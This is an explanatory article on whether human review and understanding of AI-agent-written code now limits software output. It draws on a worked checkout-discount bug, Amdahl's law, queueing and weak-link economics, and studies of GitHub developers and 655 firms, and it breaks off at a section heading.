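# Human review of agent-written code: is understanding what is built the real constraint on knowledge work?

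## How does code get from an agent into use, and who checks it?

In code review, people read a change to a program before it goes into use. Most professional software teams do this. A growing share of the changes they read comes from AI systems, which write code much faster than anyone can read it. Many engineers and some economists argue that this has moved the limit on what a software team delivers from producing code to checking and understanding it. Some extend the argument to knowledge work in general.

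### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to take 10% off orders of $100 or more. An employee gives that request to a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it has finished a programming task. The agent finds the part of the shop's code that adds up the price at checkout, edits it, runs it and fixes whatever broke. The full record of those steps, with every command and its result, is the agent's trajectory. The end product is a diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes:

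```
  subtotal = sum(item.price for item in basket)
+ if subtotal > 100:
+     subtotal = subtotal * 0.90
  total = subtotal + delivery(subtotal)
```

The plus signs mark new lines. The agent next writes two automated tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They check that, before delivery charges, a $120 basket comes to $108 and an $80 basket stays at $80. Both tests pass. The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code that others can check before accepting it.

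In code review, a colleague (human review), another AI system (AI review), or both read and judge that pull request. A human reviewer can ask questions, demand changes or approve. An approval with no written comment is called a silent approval. Someone then merges the change, accepting it into the shared code, and customers start to get the discount with the next release.

A reviewer who compares this diff with the request will notice that the shop asked for $100 or more, but the code checks for more than $100. Neither test covers a basket of exactly $100. Adding one character to the code fixes the mistake.

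The other fault is harder to find because most of it lies outside the diff. Another file sets the delivery charge, which is $12 for orders under $95 and free for the rest. An order of $102 used to ship free. The discount lowers it to $91.80, so delivery now adds $12 and the customer pays $103.80, which is $1.80 more than before. Every test still passes, and the discount is exactly what the shop asked for.

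### What review was for

Formal code review goes back to IBM. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a procedure that the company had already used for several years, according to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*. A team had four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Each studied the material alone before they met. In the meeting, a "reader" talked through the logic piece by piece, taking every branch at least once, while the others looked for mistakes. The meeting was "just to find errors", so nobody was to redesign anything or look for solutions. The author fixed the errors afterwards, and the moderator checked the fixes.

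Inspections worked, at least in the cases Fagan reported. They raised coding productivity by 23% in one IBM sample, because a mistake costs 10 to 100 times less to repair early than late. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one business program caught 82% of all the errors found in it, and no errors surfaced in its first six months of use.

It was also slow. For systems programming Fagan gave a rate of about 150 lines an hour in the meeting, after individual preparation at 125 lines an hour, and advised at most two two-hour sessions a day. A change of a thousand lines would occupy four people's meetings for the better part of two days. (Ordinary business programs went four to six times faster.)

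Most teams later replaced the meetings with a lighter form of review, in which reviewers open the diff in a tool and comment beside the lines when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird studied this form at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code, which includes readability, consistency and style conventions, was the top motive for 39%. Few put spreading knowledge or keeping the team aware of changes first, though all but one of the interviewees brought up learning unprompted. Managers also liked the transparency, because review meant nobody could change the product in secret.

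The review comments did not match the survey answers. Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% concerned code improvements. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 dealt with logical slips, mostly simple ones such as a forgotten corner case, and six raised a high-level problem. In the shop example, this is like catching the missing "exactly $100" but seldom getting as far as the delivery charge. The low number might partly reflect decent code, since a count of comments cannot show how many deep faults there were to find. But the interviews suggested another cause. Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said that people who already know a file give different feedback on it, mainly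 because it goes deeper.

So understanding was already the constraint on code review more than a decade before coding agents, which matters for deciding what to automate. Brian Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that handing review to machines would look inevitable if its only purpose had been to find defects. The choice is much less obvious if review was also how teams shared knowledge and how juniors learned to think like experienced developers.

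### Why review kept pace, and why it may not now

For a long time, nobody had to plan for review capacity. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) attributes this to the lucky fact that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. The team also learned how the system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's diffs. An agent now writes a thousand lines, often solid ones, in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

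Osmani adds that reviewers also lose the author's reasoning. A human author could explain why the code looked as it did, and reviewers checked that reasoning. An agent reasons too, but its tools usually discard the reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to infer the intent from the code. Osmani thinks better tools can fix much of this by attaching a log of the agent's decisions to the pull request. The log would not settle whether the change was the right one to make.

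All available measures show a large volume of agent-written code, though the figures differ. Fortune (2024) reported that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google in October 2024. By April 2026, Google (2026) put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said that engineers approve this code. Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing summarised in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

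Those two companies build the models, and the share is lower elsewhere. DX's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives 34% for the first quarter of 2026 and 52% for the second across clients of DX, which sells developer-productivity measurement. These figures are rough, and DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) explains that the first-quarter one comes from asking developers how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. A survey by the software company Sonar found an average of 42% for 2025, but it asked about the wider category of code that AI "generated or significantly assisted". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) rightly objects to averaging such figures into an industry-wide one.

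This measure may also be becoming less useful. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling the percentage "meaningless" now that AI influences all the code the company touches. Pichai preferred to cite rollbacks, cases where engineers withdraw a change after it has gone in, which had fallen by a third in the four weeks after Google launched a new model. The percentage also doesn't show how carefully engineers checked the code, because "approved by engineers" can mean an hour's study or a five-second click.

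### Two forms of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that review queues now limit delivery. Agents finish pull requests faster than people can review them, so review becomes the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process and where added capacity would raise output most. At Meta, according to figures Houck cites, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51% over a year and the code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was declining. Developers show little desire to make up the difference. In earlier research by Houck and colleagues, they wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review.

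The strong form is that human understanding limits knowledge work as a whole, and that the review queue is a symptom of this limit. On this view, people can direct, correct and extend only what they understand, and they do not understand things faster because a machine produces them faster. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. If a company cleared its queue by hiring reviewers, or by ending human review as some practitioners propose, and then kept shipping good software at the new speed, review would have been a bottleneck but understanding would not have been the real constraint. Unlike the weak form, the strong form also needs evidence from outside software.

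Much of the disagreement comes from using "review" for four things at once, and the discount rule separates them.

Reading time is the minutes someone spends with the diff open. A four-line diff takes a minute or two, but if the agent also tidied the rest of the checkout code, the diff for the same rule might take an hour.

Verification means establishing, by any method, that work meets its stated requirements. A test that checks that a basket of exactly $100 comes to $90 verifies one requirement without anyone having to read the code. The test doesn't check the delivery charge, because nobody stated a requirement about it.

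Understanding a system means having a mental model of it that is good enough to explain it, predict its behaviour and decide how to change it. A developer who understands the checkout this well foresees the $103.80 order before a customer complains, and can weigh whether to base delivery on the price before the discount.

Being responsible for code means answering for the result. If the shop overcharges people all weekend, somebody has to refund them, explain what happened and get the code repaired, even if that person never opened the diff. Osmani counts accountability among the things that stay with people, because "you cannot page a model at 3am".

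Any of the four can be present without the others. Tests can verify code that nobody has read, a reviewer can spend an hour on a diff and still not see why it works, and a manager can be responsible for a system without understanding any of it. A remedy for one may also do nothing for the rest. Faster tests, for example, reduce the effort of verification but don't improve the team's knowledge of the checkout.

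### What practitioners say causes what

The most systematic record of what software developers think is happening is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026). The researchers collected 38,709 public web articles (many from engineering blogs) and Reddit threads, then randomly sampled 3,100 of the relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and linked every label to a verbatim quotation. It assigned labels to 2,669 documents. The researchers used these labels to build, largely by hand, a causal diagram of 26 factors and 67 links.

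The diagram starts with volume. Agents multiply the code per developer while the number of reviewers stays the same, so each reviewer has more to read. Teams respond by reading less closely or by moving hours from writing to reviewing. Many developers find that shift draining, which also makes them read less closely. Practitioners also describe two properties of agent-written code that would cause trouble even at low volume. It looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful, so subtle bugs pass. It also arrives without a rationale, because no human formed the intent behind it. The reviewer then has no standard for judging whether the code is right, and extra effort doesn't fully make up for that.

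Several of the links form loops. Careful review is one way developers build a mental model of their system. When they skim, they build less of that model, and a gap opens between how the system works and what they understand of it. Many practitioners call this gap comprehension debt; it is also called cognitive debt. The debt makes the next review harder, which encourages more skimming. It also weakens responsibility in practice, since people feel little ownership of code that none of them has studied. The theory also proposes that reviewers who stop reading lines and concentrate on design and intent, as much current advice recommends, can accumulate cognitive debt even while paying full attention, because they never learn how the parts behave.

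The sources disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better and safer or gives false confidence. They also disagree about whether stricter review policies slow delivery. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on which changes a policy sends to a human: delivery speeds up if only risky changes are sent and slows down if every change is.

All of this is opinion. Agarwal and colleagues present the diagram as a theory for others to test, and they warn that their sources lean towards vocal early adopters, include vendors with a commercial interest, and may contain text written by a language model. Their own analysis of public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, only partly supports the theory. Among merged pull requests from agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026,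 whereas it should have risen if growing volume simply overwhelmed reviewers.

For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. In the shop's case, the developer is the employee who asked for the discount and then approved the diff.

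## Why can much faster coding leave total output almost unchanged?

Suppose a typical change at the online shop takes ten hours of people's time: three to write the code, and seven to decide what the change should do, review it, test it and release it. An agent that writes code instantly cuts the ten hours to seven. The same staff can then make about 1.43 times as many changes (10/7), and no further improvement in the agent's coding will raise that number.

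This is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument in 1967 about spreading a program over many processors. If a fraction p of the work goes N times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole speeds up by

```
1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)
```

With p = 0.3, doubling the speed of writing gives an overall speed-up of 1.18, making it ten times faster gives 1.37, and making it infinitely fast gives 1.43. Once writing is ten times faster, making it another hundred times faster adds about 4%.

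*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who direct agents. Liang treats a task as a string of E decisions. The agent cannot guess what the person wants for some fraction of them, so the person has to spell it out. Checking the work, correcting it and splitting it into pieces also take a little human time per decision, so total human effort is a constant times E. Better agents shrink the constant, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice the effort unless specifying, checking, correcting and splitting all stop taking human time. Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", since the assumptions already contain the proportionality, and lists ways in which they could fail. Tests or proofs that a machine can check might reduce the human time spent on checking to almost nothing, however large the task. An agent that learned as it worked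 might need less and less guidance as a task went on.

Amdahl's law also holds the amount of work fixed. Liang cites the classic counterpoint, Gustafson's law (1988): people who get a faster machine take on bigger jobs. The shop could use faster coding to make things that were never worth three hours of anyone's time, such as a throwaway mock-up of a new checkout page. If the staff still spent three hours in ten writing code, but wrote it ten times faster, they would produce ten times as much code and the same amount of everything else. That would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 times the work under Gustafson's law. But this figure is right only if the extra code adds no work to the other seven hours, which is nearly true of a throwaway mock-up but not of a change to the real checkout.

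### A queue in front of the reviewer

Waiting makes things worse. Say that one reviewer can get through 10 pull requests a day on average and receives 7. If they arrive at random and vary randomly in how long they take, the average time from submission to finished review, in days, is

```
W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)
```

With 7 changes arriving a day and a reviewer who can handle 10, the average time in review, W, is 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a day. The review itself takes a tenth of a day and the rest is waiting. If agents raise arrivals by 35%, to 9.45 a day, W becomes 1/(10 − 9.45), or 1.8 days. That is more than five times as long, although the reviewer works as fast as before, because most of the slack for catching up after a bad morning has gone. At 10 arrivals a day the formula breaks down, because the queue keeps growing.

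Output keeps rising as waits for review grow, until arrivals pass 10 a day. At 9.45 arrivals a day, the reviewer still finishes 9.45 changes a day, 35% more than before, although each one reaches customers later. A long wait for review is therefore a sign that the limit is near, but it can appear well before review holds down total output.

The formula assumes that there is one reviewer who never speeds up, developers ignore the backlog, every pull request goes through review, and rates stay the same long enough for the averages to settle. Real teams break all of these assumptions. Developers who see a backlog hold back their next change or ask someone else to review it. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), work piled up at review until the company began using AI review and automatic approval.

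Reviewers can also keep up by reading less carefully. To bring the wait back to a third of a day at the new volume, the reviewer has to handle 12.45 pull requests a day, which means spending about 20% less time on each. Someone tracking only waiting times would think the team had coped and would miss the drop in care.

### Weak links

Economists ask more generally how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. One well-known answer is Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, in which one bad part can ruin the whole product. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that the model was partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after its O-rings, the rubber seals between two parts, became brittle in the cold and leaked.

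In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product needs ten tasks and each has a 99% chance of going right, the product comes out right 90% of the time. If one task drops to 50% and the other nine stay at 99%, that falls to 46%. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas argues that many jobs are like this, because nobody wants a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe or a programmer whose code partially works.

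Kremer's model is about mistakes. The economist Charles Jones has developed a version about quantities, which bears more directly on a flood of code. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks "weak links" when each is essential and an unlimited amount of the others still yields only a finite total. With two inputs, code and the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, the formula is

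```
output = [ w × code^r + (1 − w) × human^r ]^(1/r)
where r = (σ − 1)/σ
```

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. The weight w measures how heavily output depends on code. Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1.

Take equal weights and σ = 0.25, the value that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate for software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, though with a weight of 0.75 on the code side. Then r = −3. If agents raise the amount of code to 2.8 times its old level while human effort stays the same, 2.8 to the power −3 is 0.046. The average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523, and 0.523 to the power −1/3 is 1.24. So 2.8 times the code yields 1.24 times the output. With unlimited code the first term vanishes, and 0.5 to the power −1/3 is 1.26. Nearly all the possible gain has already arrived at 2.8. (A weight of 0.75 would turn the two results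 into 1.52 and 1.59.)

Most software has to pass through more than one human stage. If someone must then decide what to release, and that stage follows the same formula, an input of 1.24 gives an output of 1.10, and the final output would still be 1.10 if the amount of code were unlimited.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| Elasticity (σ), equal weights | Output with 2.8 times the code | Output with unlimited code |
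|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.79 | no limit |

Output has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. The middle column varies much less than the last one, so a team with 2.8 times as much code would have trouble telling whether its elasticity is 0.75 or 2, even though the gains from better agents would eventually level off at 0.75 and not at 2.

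For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, based partly on the history of computing. A chip now holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share of income rose. The share did rise in the late 1990s, to about 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones also notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people's productivity has not risen in proportion to the number of transistors on their desks, which has grown 100 million-fold since the 1970s.

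His forecasts rest on the same arithmetic. Conversable Economist reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and raises GDP by only 19%. The formula above gives the same figure when half of the inputs are unlimited and the elasticity is 0.2. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so at that elasticity unlimited free software would add about half a percent to output, or 2% if the elasticity were 0.5.

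### How to find the bottleneck

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who turned to factory management, built a general method on this idea in the 1980s and called it the theory of constraints. Managers should find the bottleneck, get the most out of it, pace everything else to it, and only then pay for more capacity. Then they should look for the bottleneck again, because it has probably moved. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the theory to software and argues that faster code generation cannot raise the whole system's output while review and approval stay as slow as before.

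By the theory's test, a step is the bottleneck only if relaxing it raises output. In the weak-link example, a step can be more or less of a bottleneck. Before the agent arrives, 10% more code or 10% more human effort would each raise output by about 4.5%. Once code has reached 2.8 times its old level, another 10% of code raises output by 0.4%, while another 10% of human effort raises it by 9.5%. Goldratt's all-or-nothing bottleneck is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero.

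Much of the evidence for a review bottleneck doesn't meet this test. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* relies on figures from Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics. Faros found that pull requests took 91% longer to review on teams that used AI heavily, but none of the teams it compared had been given extra review capacity. The teams that used AI heavily also completed 21% more tasks, so review cannot have been a hard cap on their work. A proper test would give some teams more review capacity, leave others alone and compare how much work each group finished.

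If adding any competent programmer to read diffs raises the teams' output, they were short of reading time. If output rises only when the added people already know the system, the teams were short of understanding, and hiring more readers would waste money.

### What happens when firms reorganise

The ceiling of 1.26 assumes that people do exactly as much reviewing and releasing as before, which Demirer, Musolff and Yang call "a significant simplification". Developers who no longer write code can spend those hours on whichever steps are limiting output. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) centres its model on this shift. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Pay can even rise, since automation makes those tasks more valuable.

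If the shop's staff move the three saved hours into the other seven hours of work, that work gets 1.43 times the human effort. In the equal-weights formula, this raises the ceiling from 1.26 to 1.80 with no new hires. But once staff have stopped writing code, they have no more coding hours to move, so 1.80 is also a ceiling.

Firms can also change which work needs a person. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a team's expertise and the way it organises review, rather than the AI itself, determine whether coding agents help or harm its software. If the shop hires reviewers, or lets low-risk changes through without a human reading them, its review queue may disappear, and the slowest step may become deciding which discounts are worth offering. The weak form of the claim, which is about review queues, would then no longer apply to the shop, but the strong form still would, because choosing among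 discounts requires understanding the business and the checkout.

Coding tools seem to be moving into later stages of software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang point out that early autocomplete tools only helped write lines of code, whereas agents now prepare whole pull requests. When a tool works at a later stage, fewer human steps remain after it, so more of its gain reaches the finished product. The researchers expect the gap between code written and software shipped to narrow if tools keep moving into later stages.

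Some economists would describe the same process as a rise in the elasticity. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, tasks remain poor substitutes for one another throughout. But machines can take over more of the tasks, and this makes machines as a whole a better substitute for labour than 0.3 suggests. Historically the effect was enormous. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have vanished if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. (By productivity they mean output beyond what more capital and labour explain. Their measure of automation comes from asking ChatGPT, a step they themselves call "heroic".)

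So moving the bottleneck repeatedly can make a society much richer, but eliminating it takes a long time. If AI continues the historical pattern, their simulated growth rate reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from Bayesian Investor, objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. Both sides can accept the formula but disagree about how soon machines can do the remaining human tasks.

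A rise in the elasticity between code and human effort would be more radical. Suppose the checkout code has a fault nobody can explain. Today a developer would study it. If code were cheap enough to produce, the shop could instead have agents write twenty replacements and keep one that passes every test. More code would then replace human understanding. If that worked generally, the elasticity could reach 1 and the ceiling would disappear. But this method works only to the extent that the tests cover what the shop cares about.

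### Checking once at the end

Another way to ease the review bottleneck is to check less often. The earlier calculations assume that people must deal with each piece of an agent's work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where a firm can join neighbouring steps into a chain. AI carries out the whole chain, and a person checks only the result of the last step. If that result is wrong, the AI tries again.

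For the discount rule, an agent finds the pricing code, edits it, writes tests and drafts the pull request. If a check takes ten minutes and each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking every step and repeating the failures takes an average of 42 minutes (4 × 10/0.95). All four steps succeed together 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power), so checking once at the end and repeating all four after a failure takes an average of about 12 minutes (10/0.81). If each step succeeded only half the time, the single check would take an average of 160 minutes, compared with 80 for checking every step. The two methods take the same time when each step succeeds about 63% of the time.

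The order of the steps also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs five units of time to do any step by hand and one unit to manage an AI attempt. AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but succeeds at the difficult half only one time in ten, so the person does the difficult steps by hand. If ten steps alternate between easy and difficult, the job takes 30 units. If the five easy steps come first, a single check covers them all and the job takes 26.

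Gains can also come suddenly. Another example has two steps, one of them difficult for AI, and a cost of 18 without AI. As the AI's quality score rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the cost falls gradually to about 12.5. Beyond 0.77, it becomes cheaper to chain both steps and give the entire job to one less skilled worker, and by 0.9 the cost is about 4.2. A firm could therefore see small benefits from several generations of agents and a much larger one from the next, so today's modest gains are a poor guide to future ones.

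Some evidence suggests that work with AI forms chains. Across 872 occupations, Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI carried out fewer steps where the steps suited to it were more scattered, even after accounting for the number of suitable steps. They had to rely on records of how people used Claude, and on a language model to put each occupation's steps in order. The finding also concerns where people use AI, and provides little evidence about how well the final check works.

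The model's answer to the review problem depends on that check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues assume that the check takes the same time however many steps came before it, and that the person can tell whether the chain succeeded. Liang instead assumes that checking time grows in proportion to the output. For a pull request, Liang's assumption fits a reviewer who reads the lines, since a thousand take longer to read than four. A fixed checking time fits a reviewer who only tries out the finished checkout, but that reviewer could confirm that a $120 basket comes to $108 and never discover that a customer with a $102 basket now pays $103.80.

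Chaining would remove the review bottleneck wherever one check of constant length catches the failures that matter. Elsewhere it moves the review work to the end of the chain, where the cost of verification, which Catalini, Hui and Wu model as the scarce input, determines how much output the firm can use. Liang adds that even with perfect verification, people would still have to say what they want. Someone at the shop would still have to decide whether free delivery should depend on the price before or after the discount.

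## Does more code lead to more finished software?

Two large studies tracked what happened after developers or their firms adopted AI tools. In both, finished software increased much less than code did. At the firms, pull requests also waited longer for review. Among individual developers, however, most of the gain in code disappeared before a reviewer could have seen it.

### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

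Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, combining public records of their activity with confidential Microsoft data on who used which AI coding tool. They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a pull request.

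The researchers had to infer when each developer adopted a tool. Claude Code, for example, reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, so they dated a developer's adoption from the first time that person saved one in a public project.

A fair comparison group was harder to find, because people often start using a new tool at the beginning of a busy period. The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and had been about as active in the weeks before that pull request. Someone who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025 might be paired with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. They then compared how much each person's activity over the next 30 weeks differed from that person's earlier average.

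Choosing partners from a year earlier avoids two problems. A partner from 2025 might have been using AI without leaving a trace, and developers who still had not adopted by then may have been less active in general. But anything else that changed between the two years also gets counted as an effect of the tool.

The researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI to see how much of the effect a busy spell could produce by itself. The products were GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine. The researchers counted commits, which are saved bundles of changes, usually smaller than a pull request. Commits rose sharply in the first weeks after developers adopted either product and then fell back. After 21 to 30 weeks, the estimated increase was 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers regard as no lasting effect,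 and 23% for Docker, which may itself make developers more productive.

Supervised agents raised commits by 109% over the same period, which seems too large an increase for a busy spell to explain. Autocomplete's 36% increase stands out less from the placebo results, but in earlier field experiments, which don't have this problem, autocomplete raised productivity by roughly 26%.

The effects shrink from lines of code to releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes for its users:

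| Change after 21–30 weeks (%) | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Supervised agents | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Autonomous agents | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | – |

The rows add up to the study's headline increases of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. These totals combine estimates for different people in different years, rather than following one group through all three generations. They also include no separate release figure for autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

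The percentages are averages over people, so a developer who makes one commit a week counts as much as one who makes a hundred. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% in the most active. Weighting the four quarters by how much they produced beforehand puts the rise in total commits at roughly 70%.

### Where the gain disappears

Reviewers cannot have caused most of this shrinkage. Colleagues normally first see a change when the developer opens a pull request, and by then the 741% from supervised agents has already dropped to 65%. The estimates for autocomplete are 11% for pull requests, 14% for projects and 10% for releases. These are too close together to tell apart, so all of the measurable loss with autocomplete comes before the pull request.

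The study's model allows for this because every step in it needs human effort, including assembling lines into a correct file and files into a coherent commit. Much of that work is checking and design by the person who started the change. It may well be a human bottleneck, and understanding may well limit it, but it is separate from the time changes spend waiting for code review.

The last two columns are also imperfect measures of finished work. "Projects" counts the separate projects a developer touched in a week, so it doesn't rise when someone gets twice as much done on one project. A release counts once, however much it contains. If the online shop releases its changes every Friday, it still has one release a week when it makes twice as many changes.

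The release estimates also leave out most developers, because most had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. The estimates vary by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but were roughly unchanged among users of OpenAI's Codex, whose commits rose by 94%.

The elasticity of 0.25 comes from the autocomplete row alone. Autocomplete only helps write lines, so the researchers could treat the 228% as a boost to the first step only. They then looked for the elasticity and weight that best reproduce the other five numbers, assuming that both stay the same at every step. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous step's output. Starting from 228%, the weak-link formula with these values gives 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases.

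That is close to the measured row, except at pull requests. But it comes from fitting two adjustable numbers to five data points about a tool from 2022, and the elasticity is low largely because of the steep first drop, from lines to files. If many of the extra lines were padding, the real initial increase was smaller and the drop less steep. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion, which makes padding less of a worry there than with agents. They describe the production function as highly stylised and the result as suggestive.

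The same two numbers do not fit the results for agents. If supervised agents only helped write lines, the model would predict gains in files, commits and pull requests about two-thirds smaller than the measured ones. Autonomous agents raise pull requests by 72%, more than twice their effect on commits, because they open pull requests themselves. So agents help directly with later steps, and some of the human work that limited the gains from autocomplete limits the gains from agents less.

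All the adopters in these comparisons started in 2025 or earlier, and the tools have also changed since then. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The study ends too early to show whether software releases increased too.

### More apps, but no more use

Some of the extra code reaches the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. On Google Play, new apps fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, but have since recovered to about 60,000. The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

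Total use of new apps did not rise with the number released. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and these totals stayed flat or fell. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

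The researchers infer that the extra apps did not even give people a closer match to what they wanted, which seems too strong. If the share of new iPhone apps reaching ten ratings has fallen from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten has still risen as long as releases have grown by more than half. Releases had at least doubled by April 2026. More apps may therefore be finding a small audience, although the combined audience has not grown.

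The store data also cannot show why use stayed flat. The new apps may be poor because nobody tested and polished them. Or people may have no more time for apps and no better way of discovering them, in which case good new apps would be used no more than bad ones. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Code review is unlikely to be the cause in either case, since these apps have already passed any review and reached the store.

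### 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies instead of individuals. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows managers what their engineers are working on. In the version of 14 November 2026, the data cover January 2021 to August 2026 and include 445 million records of work by 720,542 engineers in 655 companies. The records come from GitHub, calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list agreed pieces of work, called issues. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the product, so the number of resolved issues is a better measure of finished work than the number of releases.

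Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that had adopted with the change at firms that had not. This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. The researchers think they would have, because the time a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials before adopting probably has little to do with how fast it is growing.

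Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, and 山下 (2026), in *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算 鍵は「AIのコードレビュー能力」 655社を米ハーバード大が分析*, report the November results. In the table, "assistants" are mainly autocomplete tools, and the figures for agents are changes on top of what assistants had already done:

| Change 12 months after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30.4% | +44.0% |
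| Pull requests | +20.9% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | −1.5% | +13.7% |
| Completed large features | +3.4% | +18.0% |

The rises are much smaller than on GitHub, partly because the comparison starts when a firm adopts a tool, so it includes engineers who hardly use it. The pattern is similar, though. With agents, finished issues rose 13.7%, less than a third as much as lines of code, and that rise is only borderline statistically significant.

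The estimates have changed since the August draft, which used data to March 2026 and found that lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after firms adopted agents. That draft found no significant effect on resolved issues and ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The November estimate is just above that limit. Better agents may have begun to raise finished output, or the difference may come from the later data and the changed set of firms.

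A count of issues would understate what engineers with agents finish if they took on bigger issues. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a model for the August draft to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change after adoption.

### Review at those firms

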